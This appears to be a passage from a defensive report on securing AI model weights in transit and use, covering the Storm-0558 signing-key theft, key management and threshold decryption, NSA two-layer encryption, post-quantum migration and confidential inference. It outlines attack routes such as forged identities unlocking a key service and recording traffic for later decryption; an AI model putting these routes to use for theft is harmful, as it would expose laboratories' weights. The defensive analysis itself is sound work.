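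This is the most useful measure in the table for weight transfers, because it required no knowledge of either attack and a laboratory needs only a few such machines. However, the laboratory may have to build and patch sshd itself. The host would also remain vulnerable to a backdoor in software it needs, such as the cryptographic library that sshd uses.

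## The stolen Microsoft signing key of 2023 and the management of encryption keys

A laboratory whose software contains no backdoor can still lose its weights to someone who steals a key. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft called Storm-0558, stole US officials' email using a single signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. No investigator has reported a loss of model weights, but similar keys control access to cloud services that can store and decrypt weights.

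### One key and a missing check

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system issues an access token, a short statement of who the user is, and signs it with a private key. The email service checks the signature with the matching public key before opening the mailbox. Microsoft (2023) reports that Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to forge such tokens. The agents at Hugging Face did the same three years later.

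Microsoft had separate sets of signing keys for consumer accounts, such as Outlook.com, and accounts run by employers. Storm-0558 had a consumer key, which should not have opened any government mailbox. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the error to 2018, when the company began publishing both sets of public keys at one address. Applications that used this address had to check both that a token's signature was valid and that the key was the right type for the account. Microsoft's software library made only the first check, but the email developers, who adopted the new address in 2022, assumed that it made both.

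The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of government and industry experts, counts 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts among the victims. They included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The attackers could have taken far more. The Board found that the key and the missing check together gave access to essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, concluded that in some cases the attackers could also have used the key to forge logins to SharePoint and OneDrive, which store files. Microsoft found misuse only in email, but Wiz pointed out that most of the other applications kept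 too few logs to show whether anyone had used a forged token.

### An expired key that still worked

Wiz matched the stolen key to a certificate issued on 5 April 2016, which had expired on 4 April 2021. The attackers were using the key more than two years later. According to the Board, Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. The company changed its consumer keys by hand and stopped changing them altogether that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic warning about old keys. Microsoft's systems no longer signed tokens with the 2016 key, but its services still accepted tokens signed with it.

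The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023 through an alert its staff had written for unusual mailbox access. The alert used a log that Microsoft then supplied only with a premium licence. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and discovered only on 26 June that the tokens were forged.

The accounts differ on when the key stopped working. The Board says Microsoft invalidated it on 24 June. Microsoft says it blocked tokens signed with the key in its web mail service on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June and blocked the remaining consumer use on 3 July. Microsoft's dates seem more likely to be right, because the Board itself says the forged tokens were discovered on 26 June.

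### What remains unknown about the theft

In a September 2023 post, Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. In this explanation, staff moved the dump to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft corrected the post in March 2024 because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It still thought the key had left the secure system through some operational error.

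Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the computer of an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought, but the Board found no direct evidence connecting that intrusion to the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, and at the end of the Board's review it still did not know how or when the group stole the key. Microsoft's 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, still refers to methods the company "suspects" the group used.

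Because Microsoft did not know how the thieves got one key, it could not rule out that they had taken others with it. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years.

Microsoft has since moved its token-signing keys to hardware security modules (HSMs), which are tamper-resistant devices that use keys without releasing them. It now changes the keys automatically. It also reports moving about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for employers' accounts to hardware that protects their memory. These changes should make another theft harder, whichever route the attackers took.

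### How a forged identity can unlock weights

Storm-0558 stole a signing key, which is used to prove who issued a statement, so the group could impersonate the key's owner. A stolen encryption key instead lets a thief read the data it protects. Once Microsoft's services rejected the signing key, new forgeries stopped working. But if a thief has copied an encrypted checkpoint and its data key, the laboratory can't make that copy unreadable again by changing the key.

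A forged identity can still lead to decryption, because a key management service (KMS) authorizes requests by checking the requester's identity. Suppose a cloud stores an encrypted checkpoint beside its wrapped data key, and an account called evaluator-7 has permission to read both and to use the wrapping key. An attacker forges a token for evaluator-7, downloads both files and asks the KMS to unwrap the data key. The token's signature passes verification and the account has permission, so the HSM unwraps the data key and the KMS returns it to the attacker. The attacker can now read the whole model, as Cl0p could read the files on MOVEit, even though the wrapping key never left the HSM and the encryption has no flaw.

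There is no evidence that Storm-0558 tried this. Attackers can steal a working identity instead of forging one. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attackers who used compromised service principals, the identities that programs use in Microsoft's Azure cloud, to explore accounts, delete resources and obtain credentials. NSA and CISA's *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024) warns that attackers may try to gain enough permissions to take keys directly from a KMS.

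Some cloud companies had made forgery harder before 2023. The Board reports that Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so it can reject a token it never issued. AWS has customers sign each request, and each signature authorises only one action. These designs would hinder a thief with a stolen signing key, but not one who controls the real evaluator-7 machine.

### Managing the keys for one transfer

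A laboratory sending a checkpoint to an outside evaluator could handle the keys as follows:

1. The evaluator creates a key pair inside an HSM for this transfer only. The laboratory confirms the public key through a separate channel.
2. The laboratory generates a new data key and encrypts the checkpoint with it. It wraps the data key with the evaluator's public key, then deletes its own copy of the data key.
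3. The evaluator gives one account permission to unwrap this data key, for six hours.
4. Two people approve the request to unwrap it.
5. The HSM unwraps the data key and sends it to the decrypting machine. A separate system logs the request.
6. The evaluator checks the signed manifest, then destroys the private key and every copy of the data key.

If the laboratory encrypts each transfer with a new data key, a leaked key exposes only one file. This protects a series of different checkpoints better than it protects one model sent to ten evaluators, because a thief who decrypts any one of those ten files has the whole model. In either case, investigators can tell from a leaked key which transfer to examine.

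NSA and CISA recommend HSMs for keys that protect highly sensitive data. Cloud companies offer them in several forms. On a shared HSM, only the provider's software separates one customer's keys from another's, and an attacker could sign up as a customer to look for a flaw in that software. A dedicated HSM removes this risk, but the customer needs staff who can run it properly. Whichever type the evaluator chooses, the data key must leave the HSM, because these devices are too slow to decrypt terabytes. Some systems therefore release the key only to a machine that can prove which software it is running.

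The permission should cover only unwrapping. If the same account can also change the access rules, an attacker who takes it over can extend the six-hour limit or add another account. Likewise, the person who sets the rules should not be able to decrypt. The KMS also has to enforce the time limit. Microsoft's signing key had an expiry date, but services still accepted tokens signed with it after that date.

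Two-person approval doesn't protect the key if one theft can produce both approvals, as happened in the LiteLLM attack. An attacker with a stolen identity signing key could log in as each approver in turn. Each approver should therefore sign the request with a key on their own hardware device, and the HSM should check those signatures itself instead of relying on the company's login system.

Logs are unusually easy to interpret in this case because the evaluator expects one unwrapping request. A second request is either a retry that someone can explain or a sign of theft. NSA and CISA advise against putting sensitive information in key labels, because the labels often appear in logs. A label such as "transfer 0417" reveals less than the name of an unreleased model.

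### Changing and destroying keys

The Board recommends changing identity signing keys automatically and often, for example every month. That limits how long a stolen key is useful. Changing a wrapping key achieves less, because the old key still opens anything it wrapped. If attackers copied an encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped data key in March, a new wrapping key in April does not protect that copy. A key pair made for a single transfer avoids this problem because the evaluator can destroy it afterwards.

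Destroying the private key and the data key makes every leftover copy of the encrypted file useless, including copies that attackers took from a gateway. But deleting a key in a cloud console may not destroy it immediately. NSA and CISA say that providers often keep a deleted key for a set period, during which someone may be able to restore it, and frequently guarantee its destruction only after several months. A laboratory should ask about this period before choosing a service and treat the encrypted copies as sensitive until the period ends.

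An attacker could also keep the encrypted file until a quantum computer can break the wrapping. ML-KEM, a newer public-key method for establishing shared secret keys, should resist such computers. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) says ML-KEM is already available on major platforms, though the company aims to move its own critical products to quantum-resistant methods by 2029. A laboratory can use ML-KEM for a new transfer without waiting to upgrade the rest of its systems.

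### Who holds the wrapping key

NSA and CISA describe arrangements ranging from keys that the cloud provider manages to keys that never enter the provider's systems. The table shows who could decrypt a checkpoint in cloud storage without help from anyone else.

| Holder of the wrapping key | Who can decrypt alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Storage provider | The provider, or any account allowed to read the file | One stolen login may be enough |
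| Owner, in the same cloud's KMS | The owner, or a provider able to misuse its own KMS | The same company runs the storage, the KMS and often the logins |
| Separate party | An account with access to both the file and the key, but neither company by itself | An outage at either company blocks access |

Keys that the owner manages in the same cloud help protect against a carelessly set permission on the storage folder, because reading the file also requires permission to use the key. They help much less against a thief like Storm-0558, who might forge an identity that has both permissions. A dedicated HSM under the owner's control reduces the provider's access to the key, but it does not help if a cloud service has standing permission to request decryption from the HSM, as Bedrock has with customers' keys.

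The same exception applies when a separate party runs the KMS. If that KMS answers every request from the storage service, the storage provider can in practice decrypt alone. The two companies must also actually be separate. NSA and CISA note that some cloud providers use another provider's KMS, sometimes without the customer knowing how the two providers divide the work.

The simplest way to keep the data key from the storage provider is to wrap it with the recipient's public key. The guidance warns that encrypting everything before upload is incompatible with nearly every cloud service, but a transfer only needs the service to store the encrypted data.

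### Splitting a key among three holders

The recipient's HSM can still unwrap the data key by itself. Threshold sharing removes this single point of failure by splitting a secret so that, for example, any two of three holders can recover it but one alone learns nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. In the two-of-three version, the secret is the starting height of a straight line, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can use their points to draw the line and find where it starts, but a line through just one of the points could start at any height.

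A toy example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 5, so the line is

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 17).

Modulo 17, the three shares are f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17 = 0, and f(3) = 22 = 5. Holders 1 and 3 can recover the secret together. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the line goes from 12 to 5, so twice the slope is −7, which equals 10 modulo 17. The slope is therefore 5, and the secret is f(0) = 12 − 5 = 7.

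Without another share, Holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 12. The slope could be any number from 0 to 16, so every possible secret is still equally likely. Real systems use the same arithmetic with a prime number large enough for a 256-bit key. They replace the line with a parabola to require three holders instead of two.

### Decrypting without reassembling the key

If the holders send their shares to one machine, that machine briefly has the whole key. An attacker who controls it can copy the key and then decrypt without the holders' approval. The machine that created and split the key poses the same risk because it also held the whole key. Splitting a key therefore protects it in storage, but reassembling it for use restores a single point of failure.

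In threshold decryption, each holder uses their share to do part of the calculation and sends only the result. This works because holders 1 and 3 can also recover the secret with two fixed multipliers, 10 and 8:

10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160 = 7 (mod 17).

They can do the same sum in the exponents of another number. In one common type of public-key encryption, the sender attaches a number *c* to the wrapped data key, and unwrapping requires *c* raised to the power of the private key. Suppose *c* is 9 and the private key is 7. The calculation uses remainders after division by 103, where the powers of 9 repeat every 17 steps.

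- Holder 1 calculates 9¹² = 79 and sends 79.
- Holder 3 calculates 9⁵ = 30 and sends 30.
- The decrypting machine calculates 79¹⁰ × 30⁸ = 61, which is the same as 9⁷.

The decrypting machine now has the 61 it needs to unwrap this data key, but nobody has calculated the private key or revealed a share. With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 79 to 12, but with full-sized numbers no ordinary computer could. To decrypt another checkpoint, an attacker on the machine would have to ask two holders again, and either could refuse. The holders can also create their shares jointly, so no machine ever has the whole key.

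The decrypting machine still ends up with one data key and one readable model, so it needs as much protection as before. The holders must also be independent. If all three run the same software, one flaw may expose two shares. If they answer any request that the same identity system approves, an attacker with one forged token can get two partial results without stealing a share. A large quantum computer could break the type of encryption in this example, so it should not be the only protection for weights that must stay secret for many years.

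### The risk of losing access

Each extra approval or key holder is another thing that can fail. The table assumes that each holder has a 2% chance of being compromised and a 5% chance of being unavailable when the recipient needs the key, and that these events are independent.

| Holders needed | Chance of exposing the key | Chance that nobody can decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 9.75% |
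| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |

Requiring both of two holders makes theft much less likely but nearly doubles the chance of being locked out. Requiring two of three improves on a single holder in both respects, and three of five does better still, though finding five independent holders may be difficult. All the shared arrangements would perform worse if holders' failures were correlated.

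After a failed transfer, the laboratory can make new keys and send the checkpoint again, so it can set strict rules for the keys and destroy them early. If an encrypted backup is the only surviving copy, however, losing the key means losing the model. NSA and CISA advise checking that nobody needs a key before deleting it, and taking special care of keys that investigators may need to read encrypted evidence.

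Fear of an outage can also lead an organization to weaken its security, as Microsoft seems to have done when it stopped changing its consumer signing keys. A laboratory can reduce that fear by rehearsing the whole procedure with a dummy file, including once with a key holder offline.

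## The NSA's two-layer encryption rule and the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Guarding keys well does not help if the product that encrypts the weights is faulty. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for protecting the government's classified data, requires two layers of encryption when agencies use commercial products, in case one is faulty. But two products can rely on the same mathematics, and in December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

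### Commercial products for classified data

The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) programme is founded on the principle that commercial products can adequately protect classified data if agencies layer and configure them properly, according to the NSA's *CSfC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The NSA publishes designs called capability packages, which set requirements without naming products, and each agency chooses what to buy.

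Version 1.0 of NSA's *Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (2012) covered links between separate sites. The current design for such links is version 1.3.0 of the Multi-Site Connectivity package, dated 27 March 2026. According to NSA's *Capability Packages*, it connects networks of the same classification across an untrusted network through two independent encrypted tunnels, one inside the other. In each tunnel, a gateway at one end encrypts whole packets of data and a gateway at the other end decrypts them.

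The programme's rules are meant to prevent one fault from compromising both tunnels. The inner and outer gateways must come from different manufacturers, unless the NSA has judged that two products from the same company were built independently enough. Each tunnel has its own certificate authority, the service that certifies the gateways' public keys, so an attacker who subverts one authority can impersonate gateways in only one tunnel. Administrators also manage the two layers from separate workstations.

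The NSA applies the same idea to stored data. Its Data-at-Rest package, updated to version 5.1.0 in March 2026, now includes a design in which two layers of software each encrypt the whole disk. A laboratory could use this design to protect a checkpoint that a courier carries on a drive.

### A packet's route through both tunnels

Suppose a laboratory sends a checkpoint between two of its sites in this way:

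1. The sending server puts a piece of the checkpoint in a packet addressed to the receiving server.
2. The inner gateway encrypts the whole packet, including the addresses, and puts the result in a new packet addressed to the inner gateway at the other site.
3. The outer gateway encrypts that packet and addresses the result to the other site's outer gateway.
4. The packet crosses the internet.
5. The second site's outer gateway removes the outer layer. Its inner gateway removes the inner layer and passes the original packet to the receiving server.

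| Device under the attacker's control | What the attacker can see |
|---|---|
| Router on the internet | The outer gateways' addresses, and the size and timing of the traffic |
| Either outer gateway | The inner gateways' addresses, and weights still protected by one layer |
| Either inner gateway | Readable weights |
| Sending or receiving server | Readable weights |

An attacker who controls an inner gateway can read everything sent through it, but gaining control is difficult because the outer gateway stands between the inner gateway and the internet and forwards traffic only to its partner at the other site. A remote attacker would normally have to defeat the outer gateway first, both to get in and to get the weights out. The attack is easier for an insider with direct access to the inner gateway, but end-to-end encryption of the checkpoint would protect against that insider too.

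### What independence is worth

Suppose each layer has a probability *p* = 0.05 of failing, meaning an attacker can read the data it was supposed to protect. If the failures are independent, both layers fail with probability 0.05², or 0.0025.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that also defeats the other layer. Engineers call this fraction β. The probability that both layers fail is approximately

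βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.005 + 0.045² ≈ 0.007.

These inputs are illustrative. The NSA has a risk assessment for each capability package, but these are classified, so outsiders cannot check how well the two layers have worked in practice.

Two layers are still about seven times safer than one in this example, but shared causes account for about 70% of the remaining risk. Adding a third layer exposed to the same causes would lower the probability only to 0.0051, while halving the shared fraction with two layers would lower it to 0.0048. A laboratory working towards RAND's eight layers for SL5 may therefore gain more from identifying what its existing layers have in common than from buying another product.

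Gateways from two manufacturers may share a cryptographic library or another component such as XZ Utils. One administrator may have the passwords for both gateways. The two layers may also use the same algorithm. A mathematical attack on it would then defeat both layers, even if the programmers and administrators made no mistakes.

The CSfC rules address products and administrators more than algorithms. Both tunnels use public-key algorithms from one approved list, the Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite. In March 2026, the NSA added algorithms from the suite's newer version, CNSA 2.0, to its packages for data in transit. These are "objective" requirements, which agencies should meet where they can but do not yet have to.

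### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so correcting a programming error will not remove them.

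The companies did not name the affected algorithms or key sizes, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also did not say how much computing power an attack would need, whether it would require a quantum computer, or whether both companies found the same weakness.

The companies said that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which include ML-KEM. These standards rely on different mathematics and should resist quantum computers.

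The weaknesses probably affect one or more of the older public-key methods, since the recommended remedy is to replace them. AES, the usual cipher for the data itself, is not one of NIST's post-quantum standards, so the companies' assurance does not strictly cover it. However, CNSA 2.0 still uses AES with 256-bit keys, and the NSA would be unlikely to tell the military to move quickly to a suite containing a cipher it knew to be broken.

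CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that three days earlier the NSA had called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said jointly that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are compatible because a weakness that few people can exploit today still matters to someone whose data must stay secret for decades.

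British officials took a similar position. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He thought the existing timetable was sufficient, but that organisations able to move faster should do so. In a statement, NCSC emphasised completing the highest-priority upgrades by the start of 2031. The target for the whole migration is 2035.

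US deadlines are earlier. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order moved up the federal deadline for completing the switch, from 2035 to 2030.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They had previously expected the move to take several more years. A laboratory deciding how quickly to act may do better to follow their timetable than to rely on the reassuring official language, because the two companies know what they found and also have model weights to protect.

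### Decrypting recorded transfers later

Many encrypted connections begin with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which two machines agree on a secret while sending only public numbers. In a toy version, both machines use powers of 5 and keep the remainder after division by 23. The sender chooses the private number 3 and sends 10, the remainder for 5³. The recipient chooses 7 and sends 17, the remainder for 5⁷. The sender then calculates 17³ and the recipient 10⁷. Both get a remainder of 14, which they use to make the encryption key.

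An eavesdropper sees 10 and 17. With numbers this small, anyone can work out that 10 is 5³ and then calculate the secret. With full-sized numbers, nobody has publicly shown a practical way to do it. But the eavesdropper can save the public numbers along with the encrypted weights, then wait for a better method or a quantum computer. Deleting the private numbers after the transfer does not help, because the eavesdropper could then calculate them from the recording.

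An adversary can record encrypted data now and decrypt it once that becomes possible, a strategy security engineers call "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. An adversary who could tap a cable along the route would not need to break into a gateway, and an ordinary hard drive can store a two-terabyte recording for years.

How much this matters depends on how long the weights stay valuable. If a model's commercial value halved every six months (an illustrative rate), a thief who decrypted the weights after three years would get about 1.6% of the original value. Competitors overtake models quickly, so commercial value probably falls much faster than the value of a diplomatic secret.

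The danger from misuse may last longer. A stolen model that can find flaws in software or cryptography remains useful against organisations that have not upgraded, and some have until 2035 to do so under the British timetable. An old model may also reveal training methods that its developer still uses, or private information from its training data. A laboratory should therefore encrypt transfers of today's most capable models so that a recording stays unreadable for at least a decade, even if it expects to replace the models within a year.

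Signatures are less urgent in this respect because breaking a signature method in 2032 would not reveal the contents of a transfer made in 2026. It would let an attacker forge signed manifests from then on, so a laboratory would need to re-sign its archived checkpoints with a newer method beforehand.

### Hybrid key exchange

ML-KEM hides a secret in a large system of equations to which the recipient has added small random errors. The equations would be easy to solve without the errors, but with them the task appears to be very hard, even for a quantum computer. Recovering the secret is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

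Anthropic slightly weakened confidence in this mathematics on 30 November by publishing a new theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky says even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs against the weakest version of ML-KEM. The attack is therefore irrelevant in practice, though Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run. A US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

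Hybrid key exchange avoids having to choose between the older mathematics and the newer. One common version for TLS combines ML-KEM-768, the middle of ML-KEM's three sizes, with X25519, a form of Diffie–Hellman that uses elliptic curves:

1. The sender's machine sends an X25519 public value and a new ML-KEM public key.
2. The recipient's machine replies with its own X25519 value. It also uses the ML-KEM key to produce a random secret and an encrypted copy of it, which it sends back.
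3. The sender's machine decrypts the ML-KEM secret, and both machines calculate the X25519 secret.
4. Both machines feed the two secrets into a function that mixes them into the keys for the connection.

An eavesdropper must recover both secrets to get those keys. The public values total about 2.3 kilobytes, which is negligible next to a two-terabyte checkpoint. A sender can also protect a stored file by deriving its wrapping key from both methods.

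The experts who examined Anthropic's attack broadly favour hybrids, which combine methods. Lyubashevsky advised organisations to evaluate them, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommended them. The NSA's guidance on CNSA 2.0 has not required hybrids, partly because they add complexity. The case for using a hybrid for weight transfers is strong because it adds almost no overhead and an unexpected mathematical advance could affect either method.

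Hybrid exchange and nested tunnels protect against different common causes of failure. In a hybrid, one program usually performs both calculations with the same random number generator, so a single bug could expose both secrets even though the mathematics is independent. Two tunnels from different manufacturers reduce the risk from bugs but may rely on the same mathematics. A laboratory can address both risks by using a hybrid exchange in each tunnel.

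Both ends must support the hybrid method. If one does not, the connection may fall back to an older method while the transfer appears to work normally. Whitehouse said that 70% of UK internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, but a laboratory cannot tell from that average whether a particular customer's gateway has it. The sender's software should refuse to connect without the hybrid method.

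If the recipient cannot upgrade in time, the two parties can use a pre-shared key, a secret that they install at both ends before the transfer. In its Symmetric Key Management annex, the NSA permits this as protection against quantum computers. The machines mix the pre-shared key into the connection keys, so breaking the public-key exchange is not enough to decrypt a recording of the transfer. A laboratory with five recipients could have a courier deliver a 32-byte key to each, though this would be impractical for a website with millions of visitors. Both sides should destroy the key after the transfer.

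### Why AES-256 is different

In a public-key system, the public key is mathematically related to the private key, so an attacker can try to work out one from the other. AES has no public key to analyse, and it scrambles the data over many rounds. Unless the cipher has a flaw, an attacker has to search for the key.

A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. A quantum search method could reduce the work of finding the right one to about 2¹²⁸ steps, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need around ten trillion years. The same method would find a 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps, which leaves a much smaller margin, so the longer key is worth using for weights.

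AI has made some progress against weakened versions of AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on weakened AES, found with its model Claude Mythos Preview, and an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method. The AES attack applies to a seven-round version of AES-128, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The full AES-128 has ten rounds and AES-256 has fourteen. Anthropic said in July that neither result affected systems in use.

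Claims of this kind can be hard to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can test the HAWK attack by running its code and seeing whether it recovers keys. But a modestly faster attack on AES would still be far too slow to test this way. A computer can check a proof of the speed-up, but a human expert has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

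For now, an attacker who wants weights encrypted with AES-256 would do better to attack the public-key exchange that delivered the key, or the machine that holds it. A laboratory worried about a future break in AES could encrypt the file with a different cipher, such as ChaCha20, before sending it through an AES-encrypted tunnel. The two layers need separate random keys, since one stolen key could otherwise decrypt both.

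### Whether extra layers do more harm than good

Every extra layer needs configuration, updates and someone who understands it. The NSA lists five capability packages and five annexes, with requirements for areas including keys, monitoring and wireless networks. An AI laboratory might reasonably doubt that it could run such a system without making mistakes.

The second layer makes a transfer less reliable, though the problems it creates only cause delays. If each gateway has a 1% chance of being out of service when the laboratory needs it, a single tunnel with two gateways is unavailable about 2% of the time, and two nested tunnels with four gateways are unavailable about 3.9% of the time. The layers also enlarge the traffic. If each adds 70 bytes to packets that can hold 1,500, the transfer carries about 10% more data and takes about 29 minutes instead of 27 at 10 Gbit/s. If an administrator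 forgets to allow for the extra bytes, large packets may never arrive.

Mistakes would have to be much more common before two layers became worse than one at keeping the weights secret. If the two layers share a tenth of their failures, each layer's probability of failure would have to rise from 5% to about 19%. The benefit could also disappear if staff found the tunnels so annoying that they sent checkpoints through an ordinary cloud folder instead. In the same example, an extra 4.3% chance of exposure this way would cancel the whole gain. Microsoft stopped changing its signing keys after an outage, which suggests that this kind of reaction is a real risk.

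A hurried migration can also cause trouble, because post-quantum software is newer than the software it replaces and may contain new programming errors. Lyubashevsky warned against premature changes that might do more harm than good. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA advises listing every use of vulnerable algorithms. This is a sensible first step because a laboratory can do it without changing a working system. The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring equipment that a laboratory cannot upgrade immediately.

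A laboratory with only a few security engineers should set up one layer properly before adding another. File encryption from sender to recipient, with a hybrid-wrapped data key, is the better first layer because it also protects the checkpoint in storage. The laboratory can then add a tunnel from a different supplier on a few machines reserved for transfers, and have different people administer it.

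## Confidential inference and CryptoTensors: decrypting weights only on verified hardware

The recipient of a transfer eventually removes every layer of encryption, and someone there can then copy the weights. A model from the French company Mistral leaked this way in January 2024.

Around 28 January a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. The leaked copy was quantised, with each weight stored in fewer bits, and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its model. Mensch called it an old model and did not demand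 its removal, but suggested that the poster credit Mistral.

The customer was entitled to have the weights, so encrypting the transfer would have made no difference. Mistral would have needed a way to let the customer run the model but not copy it.

### Keeping the operator out

Confidential computing is meant to allow model weights to be decrypted only on verified hardware. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, and even an administrator who controls the operating system cannot read it or attach a debugger.

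The weights still have to be readable inside the TEE, because the processor computes with them. Existing methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow. With these methods, a single pass through a model with about 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, takes several minutes.

The developer also needs to verify, through a process called attestation, that a remote machine has a TEE and is running the right software in it. When the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. The chip signs these hashes, called measurements, with a key that its maker has certified, and the developer compares them with a list of approved values.

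Large models run mainly on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out that a program on the ordinary processor handles the weights first, so both chips need protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the processor runs a confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough for a whole operating system. The GPUs start in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts their links to the processor. The developer's software checks signed evidence from both kinds of chip.

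### How the key reaches the model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running a model under these conditions. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, has since renamed itself Irregular. The design works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, wraps that key, and puts the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The host machine starts a TEE that contains a loader program and copies the encrypted weights into it.
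3. The loader creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs a document containing the measurements and the temporary public key.
4. The loader sends this document and the wrapped data key to a key service.
5. The key service checks the signature and the measurements. If the developer has approved them, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts the model.

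The host passes on every message but cannot read the data key, because the temporary private key never leaves the TEE. The loader contains no secrets, so all parties can inspect its source code. They can use reproducible builds to confirm that the running program came from that source.

With ordinary key approval, a thief who forged an authorised login could decrypt the weights. Here the thief would also need attestation evidence from approved software. This protection disappears if the thief can change the key service's rules, so its location matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options:

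- **The cloud company's own key service** is the easiest to set up. But an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights.
- **A machine the developer owns** avoids that risk, but the developer has to build a secure key service and check the attestation evidence correctly.
- **A key service inside the TEE** can create the key there and never let it out. This is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage. The two companies conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require it.

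For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. The developer must also withdraw approval from old loaders, because an attacker could run one with a known flaw on genuine hardware, obtain the key and use the flaw to take the weights.

### Whom the developer still has to trust

The design removes the need to trust the host's operating system and its ordinary administrators. A long list of other parties remains.

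| Party | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Makers of the processor and GPU | A flaw or leaked key lets attackers read memory or forge evidence |
| Hardware suppliers and couriers | Someone tampers with a machine before installation |
| Operator of the building and machines | Staff with physical access attack the hardware, or switch it off |
| Attestation service | It accepts false evidence |
| Administrators of the key service | They approve the wrong software or decrypt the weights themselves |
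| Authors and builders of the loader and its libraries | The program leaks the weights |
| Certificate authorities for the connection | An attacker impersonates the key service |
| The developer's own staff | They copy the unencrypted original |

Some of these parties may be the same company. NVIDIA makes the GPUs and also runs a service that checks their evidence. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says the company relies on Intel Trust Authority to check the machines in its encrypted product. Those machines may contain Intel processors.

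The protection described in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers models on customers' premises, does not extend to a compromised key-release administrator, vulnerable code inside the TEE, physical attacks, or side channels (clues such as timing or power use). A TEE also cannot stop customers from training a rival model on the answers they receive.

### Inside a CryptoTensors file

The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design does not specify a format for the encrypted weights. *CryptoTensors*, by Zhu (Huawei), Li and colleagues (2025), proposes one that extends safetensors, the format that stores numbers without runnable code.

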